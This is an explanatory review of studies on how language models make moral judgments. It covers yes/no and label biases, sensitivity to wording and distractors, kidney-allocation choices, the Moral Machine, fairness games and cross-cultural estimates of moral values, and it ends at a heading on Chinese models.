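A lot of later work draws on 1,367 scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues put to 28 models in 2023. According to The Decoder, some are clear-cut, such as whether a driver should brake for a pedestrian or accelerate, while others are ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die if she asks.

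*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) turned the ambiguous scenarios into pairs with opposite defaults. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend will go ahead unless stopped, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, two "yes" answers as action bias, and one of each as a consistent view about the deer.

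| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The larger model in each family was more consistent than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash more often recommended acting in both versions.

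These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues kept only the 218 scenarios on which AI personas with different moral philosophies disagreed. On those, the eight models answered "no" twice, on average, 30 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for scenarios drawn at random from the full set of 657.

A more basic problem with the deer example is that "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would get the same score as one biased towards inaction. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the second version would separate the two, because "yes" would then mean inaction. Cheung and colleagues had already found that most of their models lean towards "no", so some of what this benchmark counts as omission bias is probably a bias towards answering "no".

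Models also lean towards "no" on questions that aren't about morality. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. In English, changing "valid or void?" to "is it valid?" raised the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 percent. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. People answering surveys tend to do the opposite and agree with statements regardless of content. By one estimate, that effect is about 10 percent.

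The published counts don't support Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" even when it signals agreement. A consistent model would answer "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" as often as it picks "valid" in the neutral version. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option, such as "valid", 2,915 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to the question about disagreeing only 1,390 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than a consistent model would. The models seem to have leaned towards rejecting the statement, whether that took a "yes" or a "no", or they may have partly overlooked the "dis" in "disagree".

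### The dilemmas rerun on 2026 models

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these explanations with 20 dilemmas, nearly all from Cheung and colleagues. Ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave 1.35 million answers in total, using different amounts of reasoning. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the instructions.

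Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest gap. When the instructions said "yes or no", it endorsed the same course of action 91 percentage points less often if endorsing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". According to the published figures, 70 of these points came from the model's preference for the word "no" and 21 from its preference for whichever option came last. If the instructions said "no or yes", the two preferences would oppose each other, so the gap would fall to 49 points. These estimates are less certain than most in the study because this model gave fewer usable answers than planned.

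The newest models no longer share a lean towards "no". Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes", and GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had almost no lean, even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. That is a strong result, because wording can sway a model most when it has no firm view. Wording, order or labels still affected every model in at least one test. Huang did not adjust for the number of tests, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

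GPT-5.6 Luna looked unbiased when it answered "yes" or "no", but not when Huang replaced those words with letters. Without reasoning, it then favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias. It tended to agree both that it approved of an act and that it opposed the same act. When Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of just swapping "approve" for "oppose", the bias shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

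### Changing the labels

Relabelling the answer options can change a model's answers even though the dilemma stays the same. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study by Takemoto. In that study, models chose "Case 1" or "Case 2" to decide which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes would hit. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B didn't always give a usable answer, and when it did, it almost always chose "(B)". The preferences researchers would have inferred from its answers, such as for saving the young or the old, almost entirely reversed.

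The earlier study had not balanced its options, so a model that always picked the same label wrongly appeared to have moral preferences. In about three quarters of the dilemmas about numbers, "Case 1" spared more people, so a model that tended to pick "Case 1" appeared to favor saving lives.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tested four open models on 16 versions of each prompt. The versions differed in labels, order, punctuation and other small details.

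| Model | Verdicts changed by switching to "(A)" and "(B)" | Same verdict in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% |

They conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The results for Llama 3.1 70B on pairs that differed in only one respect suggest a milder conclusion. Its choice between humans and pets varied across three prompts in 16 percent of cases. Its choice between men and women varied in 70 percent, close to the 75 percent expected from random guessing. So the model had a fairly stable preference for saving humans and practically none between men and women. Many people would say it shouldn't prefer either sex. A model that is indifferent but has to choose will pick on some basis, which could be an option's label.

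This defence doesn't help researchers who want to report a model's preferences, because if they use only one set of labels, they may mistake the tie-breaker for a moral view.

### Retelling a story and changing the instructions

Longer stories give a model more information, and its verdicts on them are more stable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 Reddit posts about everyday conflicts and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, since the models' verdicts changed on 4 to 13 percent of posts when they were given the same text again.

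Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts. One version kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon, and the other described the narrator as "the main person". Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict. But a change of narrator is a better reason to change a verdict than a change of label, because people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave things out, and a reader may reasonably trust a neutral account more.

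Changing the instructions also changed some verdicts. Verdicts matched only 67.6 percent of the time across prompts that asked for a verdict in a fixed format but differed in layout or in whether the explanation came first. When the comparison also included a prompt with the story but no instructions, only 35.7 percent of verdicts were the same across all the prompts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions matter more than anything else they varied. But they tested the instructions on a smaller sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", the verdict most likely to change. That sample was probably harder than the full set, so the percentages from the two aren't directly comparable. Sorting the free answers into five categories also added noise. Two people who sorted answers by hand agreed on 66 percent of a sample chosen to include many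 unclear ones. They agreed on 89 percent when they only had to say whether the narrator was at fault.

### Text that has nothing to do with the dilemma

Experiments have suggested that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they hear a lawnmower, although critics question some of this research. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues ran a similar test on models by putting short, irrelevant passages before a dilemma. The passages described pleasant things such as a picnic, neutral ones such as getting ready for work, and unpleasant ones such as a bad smell.

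On the ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer's set, the passages shifted the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. A shift of this size often leaves the most likely answer unchanged, as when a probability falls from 95 to 80 percent.

The results on clear-cut scenarios are more worrying. Unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the action that followed moral rules. Across all the models, unpleasant passages lowered this rate by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so at least 20 points of Llama's drop came from adding a passage at all, whatever its mood.

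Mood mattered much more when Gemma 3 4B judged everyday acts from the Norm Bank, the collection used to train Delphi. Unpleasant passages made it 53 points more likely than neutral ones to call an act wrong. Three of the four models tested were very small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and are probably easier to distract than the chatbots most people use. But the judgments of GPT-4.1, the only large model, also shifted by at least 10 points on the ambiguous scenarios. The researchers didn't run the same test on people, so the results can't show whether models are more distractible than humans.

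### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

A small change in wording can also change the question being asked, as when Schröder and colleagues changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully" convicted. A model should then change its answer. The 1,296 prompts in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) also vary the question. Each is about someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by anyone from a stranger to a close relative. It asks either whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it.

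The six models, which included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, almost always answered that reporting was right, at a median rate above 90 percent. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. When asked what they would do themselves, they gave answers closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions about people. In one example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burgling a house, but predicted that people wouldn't, out of loyalty.

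The paper treats these differences as an inconsistency that could lead to misaligned behaviour. This seems too harsh. A person can consistently think that reporting a friend is right and that most people wouldn't do it, and users may want an adviser whose decisions follow its view of what is right.

Researchers who use models in place of participants to forecast behaviour should ask the models what people would do, because a model's answer about what it would do mostly reflects its judgment of what is right. The study did not compare the models' predictions with how often witnesses actually report crimes, so it can't show how accurate they are.

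### When contradictory advice reaches users

Inconsistent advice does more harm if people heed it, and Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found early evidence that they do, in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the researchers asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed US residents a version of the trolley problem and one of six of ChatGPT's answers.

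The advice swayed people's verdicts on diverting the trolley and on pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. In the bridge case, it changed which verdict the majority gave. Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference. Eighty percent said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice. But the verdicts people said they would have reached alone also depended on which advice they had read, so they evidently underestimated its influence.

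The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They had presumably read the advice more carefully than the rest, so the effect on a typical user may be smaller. Krügel and colleagues found that opposite advice leads people to opposite verdicts. But they didn't count how often ChatGPT took each side or check whether it contradicted itself when they repeated the same wording, so we can't tell from their study how much of ChatGPT's contradiction came from the wording.

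People may not follow today's models as readily on decisions with real stakes. In the donation experiment, GPT-5.5's advice had little or no effect on what people gave. Maier told PsyPost that the effect of biased advice on people's judgments in practice is still an open question.

### What reduces the effect of wording

The simplest precaution is to ask the question both ways and average the results. Suppose a model endorses an act 20 percent of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes" and 80 percent when it means answering "no". The average, 50 percent, is an estimate of the model's view of the act, and the 60-point gap measures its preference for the word "no". Either question alone would have wrongly suggested that the model has a clear view. Averaging over both orders of the options likewise cancels a preference for the first or last one. Shaw and colleagues did this for the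 scenarios from Scherrer's set.

Paraphrases help too, especially with rating scales. Huang had models rate the acceptability of each course of action in 24 ways, varying the scale, wording and endpoints. The ratings typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while gaps on the yes-no questions reached 0.9.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps much less. When Huang asked for the same rating several times, 40 percent of the questions got an identical answer every time. In the typical model, random variation between repeats explained only about 10 percent of the differences between versions of a question, so averaging over repeats would leave most of those differences. Repeats can still help identify verdicts that are likely to change with the wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that such changes were more likely when a model had given inconsistent verdicts on the original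 text.

Researchers can also omit the answer options. Huang let models say in their own words what they would do, and had two other models classify the decisions. Over 97 percent of the answers committed to a course of action, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers they both scored. The resulting verdicts correlated strongly with the ratings, typically at 0.87. This works for dilemmas with two options, but free answers are harder to classify when there are five possible verdicts, as with the Reddit posts.

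More reasoning often helps, but not reliably. A reasoning budget reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's 91-point gap by about 70 points, and Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 mini, however, developed a lean towards "yes" when it reasoned a little. Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will do any, and at low effort Claude Sonnet 4.6 did none on 96.5 percent of calls. In the deer study, prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced double "no" answers, but sometimes replaced them with double "yes" answers.

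Most of these methods are for researchers, who can ask a question dozens of times. Someone who wants advice usually asks once and can't tell whether a confident "no" reflects the dilemma or how they worded the question. Asking the opposite question in a new chat is an easy way to find out.

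## Fairness in allocating organs, sparing lives and splitting money

Questions of fairness are about who gets something that can't go to everyone, while most of the dilemmas so far were about whether someone should act. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models an extreme case in which two patients need the only available kidney, and the one who goes without will probably die within a year. They took the pairs of patients from earlier experiments on people so they could compare each model's choices with human ones.

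### Age, drinking and dependents

In the first set of 14 pairs, the patients differ in age (18 to 90), drinking before diagnosis (up to two drinks a day) and number of dependent children (up to two). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, two versions of DeepSeek and three of Gemini each answered the set 60 times. When only age or only drinking differed, the models mostly chose the same patient as the human majority, which favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. The models disagreed with each other about dependents. People tended to favour the patient with more, as did GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave the kidney to the patient with fewer.

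A second set of pairs shows how much each attribute counts. The human answers come from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), which first asked 100 people which facts about a patient ought to matter. Eighty named age (which the question had used as an example), 53 named health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, 44 named general health, and 18 named dependents. The researchers then invented eight patients. Each was aged 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs.

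Dickerson and colleagues gave each model the same 28 choices 30 times and counted how often it chose each patient. Subtracting the four old patients' average rate from the four young patients' average rate gives a rough weight for age, and the same method works for drinking and health. The highest possible weight is 57 percentage points, which results from always deciding by that attribute when the two patients differ on it.

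| Who chose | Weight of youth | Weight of light drinking | Weight of good health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 32 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44 | 40 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 41 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37 | 43 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 45 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 | 49 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 52 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53 | 30 | 18 |

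When choosing which patient should receive an organ, people gave the most weight to age. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama clearly gave the most weight to drinking, and Llama decided almost entirely on that basis. The DeepSeek models decided almost entirely by age. They preferred a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer to a healthy old patient who hardly drank, whereas people on average preferred the old patient.

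Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people weigh the attributes more flexibly than the models do. The win rates alone can't establish this because they are averages over 289 people. If some participants always decided by age and the rest always decided by drinking, the average would look like a compromise even though no participant had weighed both.

The models' priorities also depended on whether they could see their earlier answers, as they could in the main experiment. When the researchers asked every question in a new chat, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped putting drinking first and strictly put age first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was called "Patient A" whenever a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same health. So the weights in the table describe how a model chose in one kind of conversation and can't be taken as its settled values.

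Another set of patient pairs, from an earlier study, included some designed to divide opinion. When one patient was better on every attribute, typically more than 90 percent of the 150 human respondents chose that patient, and so did the models. In several of the contested pairs, most models disagreed with the human majority. They often chose against a patient with a record of serious crimes, even if that patient had child dependents or drank less. They also gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity.

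These results don't show that the models would allocate real kidneys badly, because real allocation depends heavily on medical compatibility, which the pairs leave out. The human participants had no specified medical training, according to *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State University news article about the study. They represent one part of the public and came mostly from a WEIRD population (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). A transplant committee might weigh the attributes differently.

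### The option to flip a coin

On the 14 pairs, about 17 percent of human answers went against the majority. When a model was run repeatedly, it departed from its own usual choice only 0.2 to 6.3 percent of the time. A forced choice can't show whether people also hesitate, so Dickerson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third option, to flip a coin.

The human answers come from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which gave two groups the same 15 pairs of patients. One group had to choose a patient, and the other could flip a coin instead, which it did in 275 of 930 answers (30 percent). The option made the most difference on the tenth pair, where 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, while 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin chose to flip it.

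Many people who flip a coin to choose between patients apparently have a preference but don't want it to decide who lives. When people had to choose a patient, they picked the more popular one 83 percent of the time. When people could flip a coin instead, those who still chose a patient picked the popular one 89 percent of the time. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people in the first group who would have flipped a coin must have picked the popular patient about 71 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected if they were indifferent.

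McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations for why people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, in a larger experiment where 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients. Some participants seemed to flip when the patients were too similar, and others when both seemed to deserve the kidney. No single explanation fitted everyone. Twenty-six participants never flipped, so a model that always chooses a patient resembles a minority of people.

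The models almost never flipped the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it most often, but still much less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording mattered somewhat for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time on two of the pairs when it answered each question in a new chat, so the models were evidently able to choose it. Some of the difference from people may come from post-training, which rewards models for giving users an answer, but the study didn't test this.

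The researchers gave four open models extra training on 3,960 choices by McElfresh's participants, with the coin flip as an option. Qwen 3 14B's accuracy at predicting people's answers rose from 45 to 66 percent, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data (64 percent). The trained models also chose to flip a coin more often, but more than 60 percent of their flips were on pairs where the person had chosen a patient.

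The task was hard because the models didn't know whose answer they were predicting. If people choose to flip a coin on 30 percent of pairs, and a model picks pairs to flip on at random, 70 percent of its flips will fall on pairs where the person had chosen a patient. The trained models may therefore have learned roughly how often people flip a coin, but little about which pairs they do it on.

### The Moral Machine

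The Moral Machine is a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each scenario offers two outcomes, and the potential victims vary in nine ways, such as whether they are humans or pets, young or old, many or few, and crossing legally or illegally.

Because the scenarios combine these attributes at random, researchers can estimate how much each one matters. They use the **average marginal component effect**, the change in the chance of being spared when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. Suppose people spare the younger group 75 percent of the time and the older group 25 percent. The effect of youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the attribute makes no difference, and 1 means it always decides the outcome.

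Researchers measure the distance between a model's judgments and people's by subtracting the human effect from the model's for each attribute, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. If two human effects are 0.5 and 0.3 and the model's are 0.9 and 0.1, the differences are 0.4 and −0.2. Their squares add up to 0.20, so the distance is about 0.45.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) calculated this distance over all nine attributes for 52 models, using 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios for each. GPT-4 came closest to people, with distances of 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the version. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, but open models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9.

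A model that chose at random would have an effect of 0 for every attribute. Its distance from people would be about 1.1, calculated from the rounded human effects in the paper. By this measure, the typical open model was no closer to people than a random one.

Newer versions did not reliably come closer.

| Models, from older to newer | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024), GPT-4 (April 2024), GPT-4o | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9–1.0 |
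| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Gemma 2B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Gemma 2 2B | 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 |

Among open models, larger ones tended to make judgments closer to people's (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54). Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that greater capacity may lead to more human-like judgments. But they used the same prompts as Takemoto's earlier study, and Oh and Demberg found that small models in that study often chose by the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". Large models may have been closer to people partly because their choices depended more on the victims than on the labels. Choosing by label could also explain some of the small models' erratic results in the table.

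GPT-4 had strong preferences, mostly in the same direction as people's, so labels can't explain its results. Its effects for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. In a direct choice between the two, an effect of 0.6 means sparing the favoured side 80 percent of the time, and 0.9 means 95 percent. GPT-4 also exaggerated people's slight preferences for women over men and for pedestrians over passengers. The only clear reversal reported was GPT-4's slight preference for overweight people over fit ones.

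A model that exaggerates a human preference can be the same distance from people as one that reverses it. For example, the human effect for sparing pedestrians over passengers is 0.1, so models at 0.5 and −0.3 are both 0.4 away, even though the second would sacrifice pedestrians to save passengers. We can therefore use the distance to rank models by their overall similarity to people, but we need the individual effects to see what kind of mistake a model makes.

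It is also unclear whether a carmaker should want a model that matches human judgments exactly. Survey respondents favoured people who were physically fit or had high social status. Germany's ethics code for automated driving calls for equal treatment regardless of personal characteristics, so a model that followed it would have to ignore both traits and would match respondents less closely. The match also depends on which people researchers compare the model with and which language they use.

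### Dividing a sum of money

Economists have studied fairness for decades with two games. In the **dictator game**, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In the **ultimatum game**, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Most people don't play as if they cared only about money. If they did, they would give nothing as dictators and accept any offer above zero in the ultimatum game. In typical experiments, dictators give away roughly a quarter of the money on average. Offers in the ultimatum game are usually between 40 and 50 percent, and people often reject offers below 20 percent, giving up money to punish a player they consider unfair.

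Playing both games helps to separate two reasons for generosity. A player who offers $5 in the ultimatum game may think an equal split is fair or may just fear rejection. If the same player gives $2 as a dictator, fear probably explains much of the difference. A model that offered half in both games would match people fairly well in the ultimatum game but be about twice as generous as people in the dictator game, so a study that used only the ultimatum game would overstate how closely the model matches people.

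The donation experiment with GPT-5.5, described earlier, was close to a dictator game with a charity as the recipient. People who decided without advice gave 31 percent of the money. GPT-5.5 gave all of it, but suggested much smaller amounts to the people it advised.

This gap is a good reason not to treat a model's own offers as estimates of human ones. A person who gives away £97 loses that money, whereas a model loses nothing. The same problem affects rejections in the ultimatum game. A person who turns down $1 out of $10 gives up a dollar, but a model gives up nothing, so its rejection can show only which offers it treats as unfair or expects people to refuse. Asking the model what people would do avoids this problem, but these games appear in so many papers and textbooks that its training data probably includes human results. A version with unfamiliar rules or an unusual sum would be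 a better test.

### Equality, need, merit and total benefit

An equal split is an obvious choice when both players value the money equally and neither has earned it. With other goods, people appeal to different principles. Suppose a school has six hours of tutoring for two pupils. Each hour would raise Ana's exam mark by three points and Ben's by one.

| Division | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
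|---|---|---|---|
| All six hours to Ana | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Three hours each | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 1.5 hours to Ana, 4.5 to Ben | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Giving Ana all six hours produces the most total benefit. Of the other two divisions, one gives the pupils equal hours and the other gives them equal gains. Someone who cared most about need would favour the pupil with the lower mark, and someone who cared about merit might favour the one who had worked harder. The instruction to "be fair" doesn't specify which of these standards to apply.

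In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested how models interpret that instruction. When told to be fair, several leading models tended to favour improving collective welfare over distributing benefits equally. Their choices depended somewhat on how the researchers described people's preferences, and less on the real-world setting. Models followed a particular principle best when the prompt stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fairness", because that word led them to mix in their own ideas of what is fair. For the tutoring example, that would mean asking for the division that makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, which is 4.5 points each.

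A leaning towards total benefit would also explain some of the kidney results. Years of life gained and hours of work afterwards are benefits of the transplant, and the models gave both more weight than people did. Time on the waiting list has more to do with whose turn it is, and people gave it more weight than the models did. GPT-5.5's donation fits too, since £97 does more good spent on malaria prevention than kept by a language model.

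The models' choices also seem to reflect judgments about merit, not only total benefit. A criminal record has little to do with how much good a kidney would do, yet other attributes often didn't outweigh it. Heavy drinking is ambiguous, because it may suggest a worse outcome or make the patient seem responsible for the illness. Human participants cared more about heavy drinking than about skin cancer in remission. Some may have been assigning blame, but the experiment can't separate this from a concern about health.

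### Firmness where people hesitate

The models' firm answers can make a decision look more settled than it is. On the tenth kidney pair, most people who could choose a coin flip preferred it. A doctor who asked a model and got a firm "Patient A" would not learn this from the answer. John Dickerson, a co-author of the study, told Fetzer that people recognise when there is no single correct answer and settle on rules through open debate, and that AI models often don't reflect this.

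A model's firmness also matters more when many people use it. Suppose 80 percent of doctors would give a kidney to the younger of two patients. The older patient would get it about one time in five if each doctor decided separately, but never if every hospital followed a model that always chose the younger one. McElfresh and colleagues raise a similar concern about surveys that force people to choose. When two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four, participants who must choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. A system trained only on the forced answers would treat one extra drink a week as a reason to deny a patient a kidney.

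There is also a good case for firmness. Patients can reasonably object if their chance of a kidney depends on which doctor is on duty, and fixed rules exist partly to prevent this. The 17 percent of human answers that went against the majority mostly reflect disagreement between people, and reproducing that disagreement at random wouldn't make a decision fairer to the patient who lost. People's hesitation may not be worth imitating either. Hadi Hosseini, who led the kidney study, suggests that people may choose the coin flip to avoid responsibility for the outcome. That is understandable in a survey, but a hospital has to give the kidney to someone, and a coin flip gives both patients an equal chance even if one has a slightly better claim.

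This defence works only if firm models are also consistent, and several of these were not. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient on 36 percent of the 14 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preference on 43 percent when the pairs came in a different order. Nearly all of these changes involved dependents. Choosing a patient by the order of the descriptions is no better than choosing by a doctor's whims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the study, didn't change its preferred patient under any of these variations, so the defence may suit newer models better.

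Even a perfectly consistent model might follow a rule that nobody chose. A transplant authority that prioritizes age over alcohol use can explain its decision, and patients can challenge it. If DeepSeek-R1 prioritizes age and Llama 3.3 70B prioritizes alcohol use, the difference probably comes from how their makers trained them, and a hospital that picked one for its price would adopt its priorities without meaning to. Consistency is an advantage when people have agreed on the rule and the model only applies it.

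For research and advice, it matters more that the model reports disagreement accurately. A model that stands in for participants has to reflect the 35 of 62 people who would flip the coin. An adviser can recommend one patient and add that many people would hesitate. Dickerson and colleagues similarly propose that systems supporting ethical decisions show several plausible recommendations and how often people favour each. They suggest training models to match the whole distribution of human choices instead of one answer at a time. Such a model would still have trouble guessing whether a particular person will hesitate, but research and advice only require an estimate of how many people do.

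## Moral values across countries

Many of the human answers in the comparisons so far came from the United States and Britain, and people elsewhere often judge differently. A question asking a model how many people would flip a coin to decide who gets a kidney therefore needs to specify the population.

Researchers test models on other countries in two ways. They can ask a model to describe a country's values, for example by estimating how the average Moroccan would answer a survey question. Or they can ask the model the survey question directly, perhaps in Arabic, and compare its default answer with Moroccans' answers. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, as an American sociologist who has studied Morocco probably would.

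### Estimating the values of 48 nations

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (PNAS, 2026), Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested how language models describe moral values in different countries, using the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a few innate kinds of moral concern but weight them differently. Aksoy (2024) explains in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* that critics thought the first version best suited WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations and treated fairness too simply. The second version therefore splits fairness in two, and has 36 statements covering six foundations.

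| Foundation | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Care | Not hurting others, physically or emotionally |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate leaders and for tradition |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination |

People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). One Loyalty statement is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country."

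*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the experiment. The human ratings came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, and the researchers weighted them to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, estimated how the average person in each country would rate each statement. Ten runs per statement produced 103,680 estimates. The researchers ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

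The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among the moral foundations, they tended to overestimate Care and Authority in Western nations, and they underestimated Equality and Purity in most nations, especially less Westernized ones. The distance between estimates and survey answers across all six foundations was largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. A map of GPT-4o's errors in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) shows more accurate estimates of overall concern for Western nations.

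The researchers had expected the models to credit Western societies with more moral concern, much as people think better of groups like their own. But the regional pattern could also arise if the models barely distinguish between countries. Suppose people average 3.2 across the six foundations in one country and 4.0 in another, and a model estimates 3.4 for both. It overestimates the first by 0.2 and underestimates the second by 0.6, without favouring either country. Zewail told Sales (2025) that the models seem to treat everyone as endorsing moral values to the same degree. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) also reports that models compress the differences between countries.

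Such levelling can't explain why the models got some foundations wrong in the same direction nearly everywhere. Religious people score higher on Equality and Purity, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), so the models' low estimates for both could be because religious people wrote too little of the training text. But religious people also score higher on Authority, which the models overestimated in the West.

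Two checks make it less likely that the result depends on English or on this questionnaire. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated non-Western populations. The researchers also found the same pattern in data from 63 countries using a different theory, which divides morality into seven forms of cooperation, such as reciprocity and bravery.

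### China and the models built there

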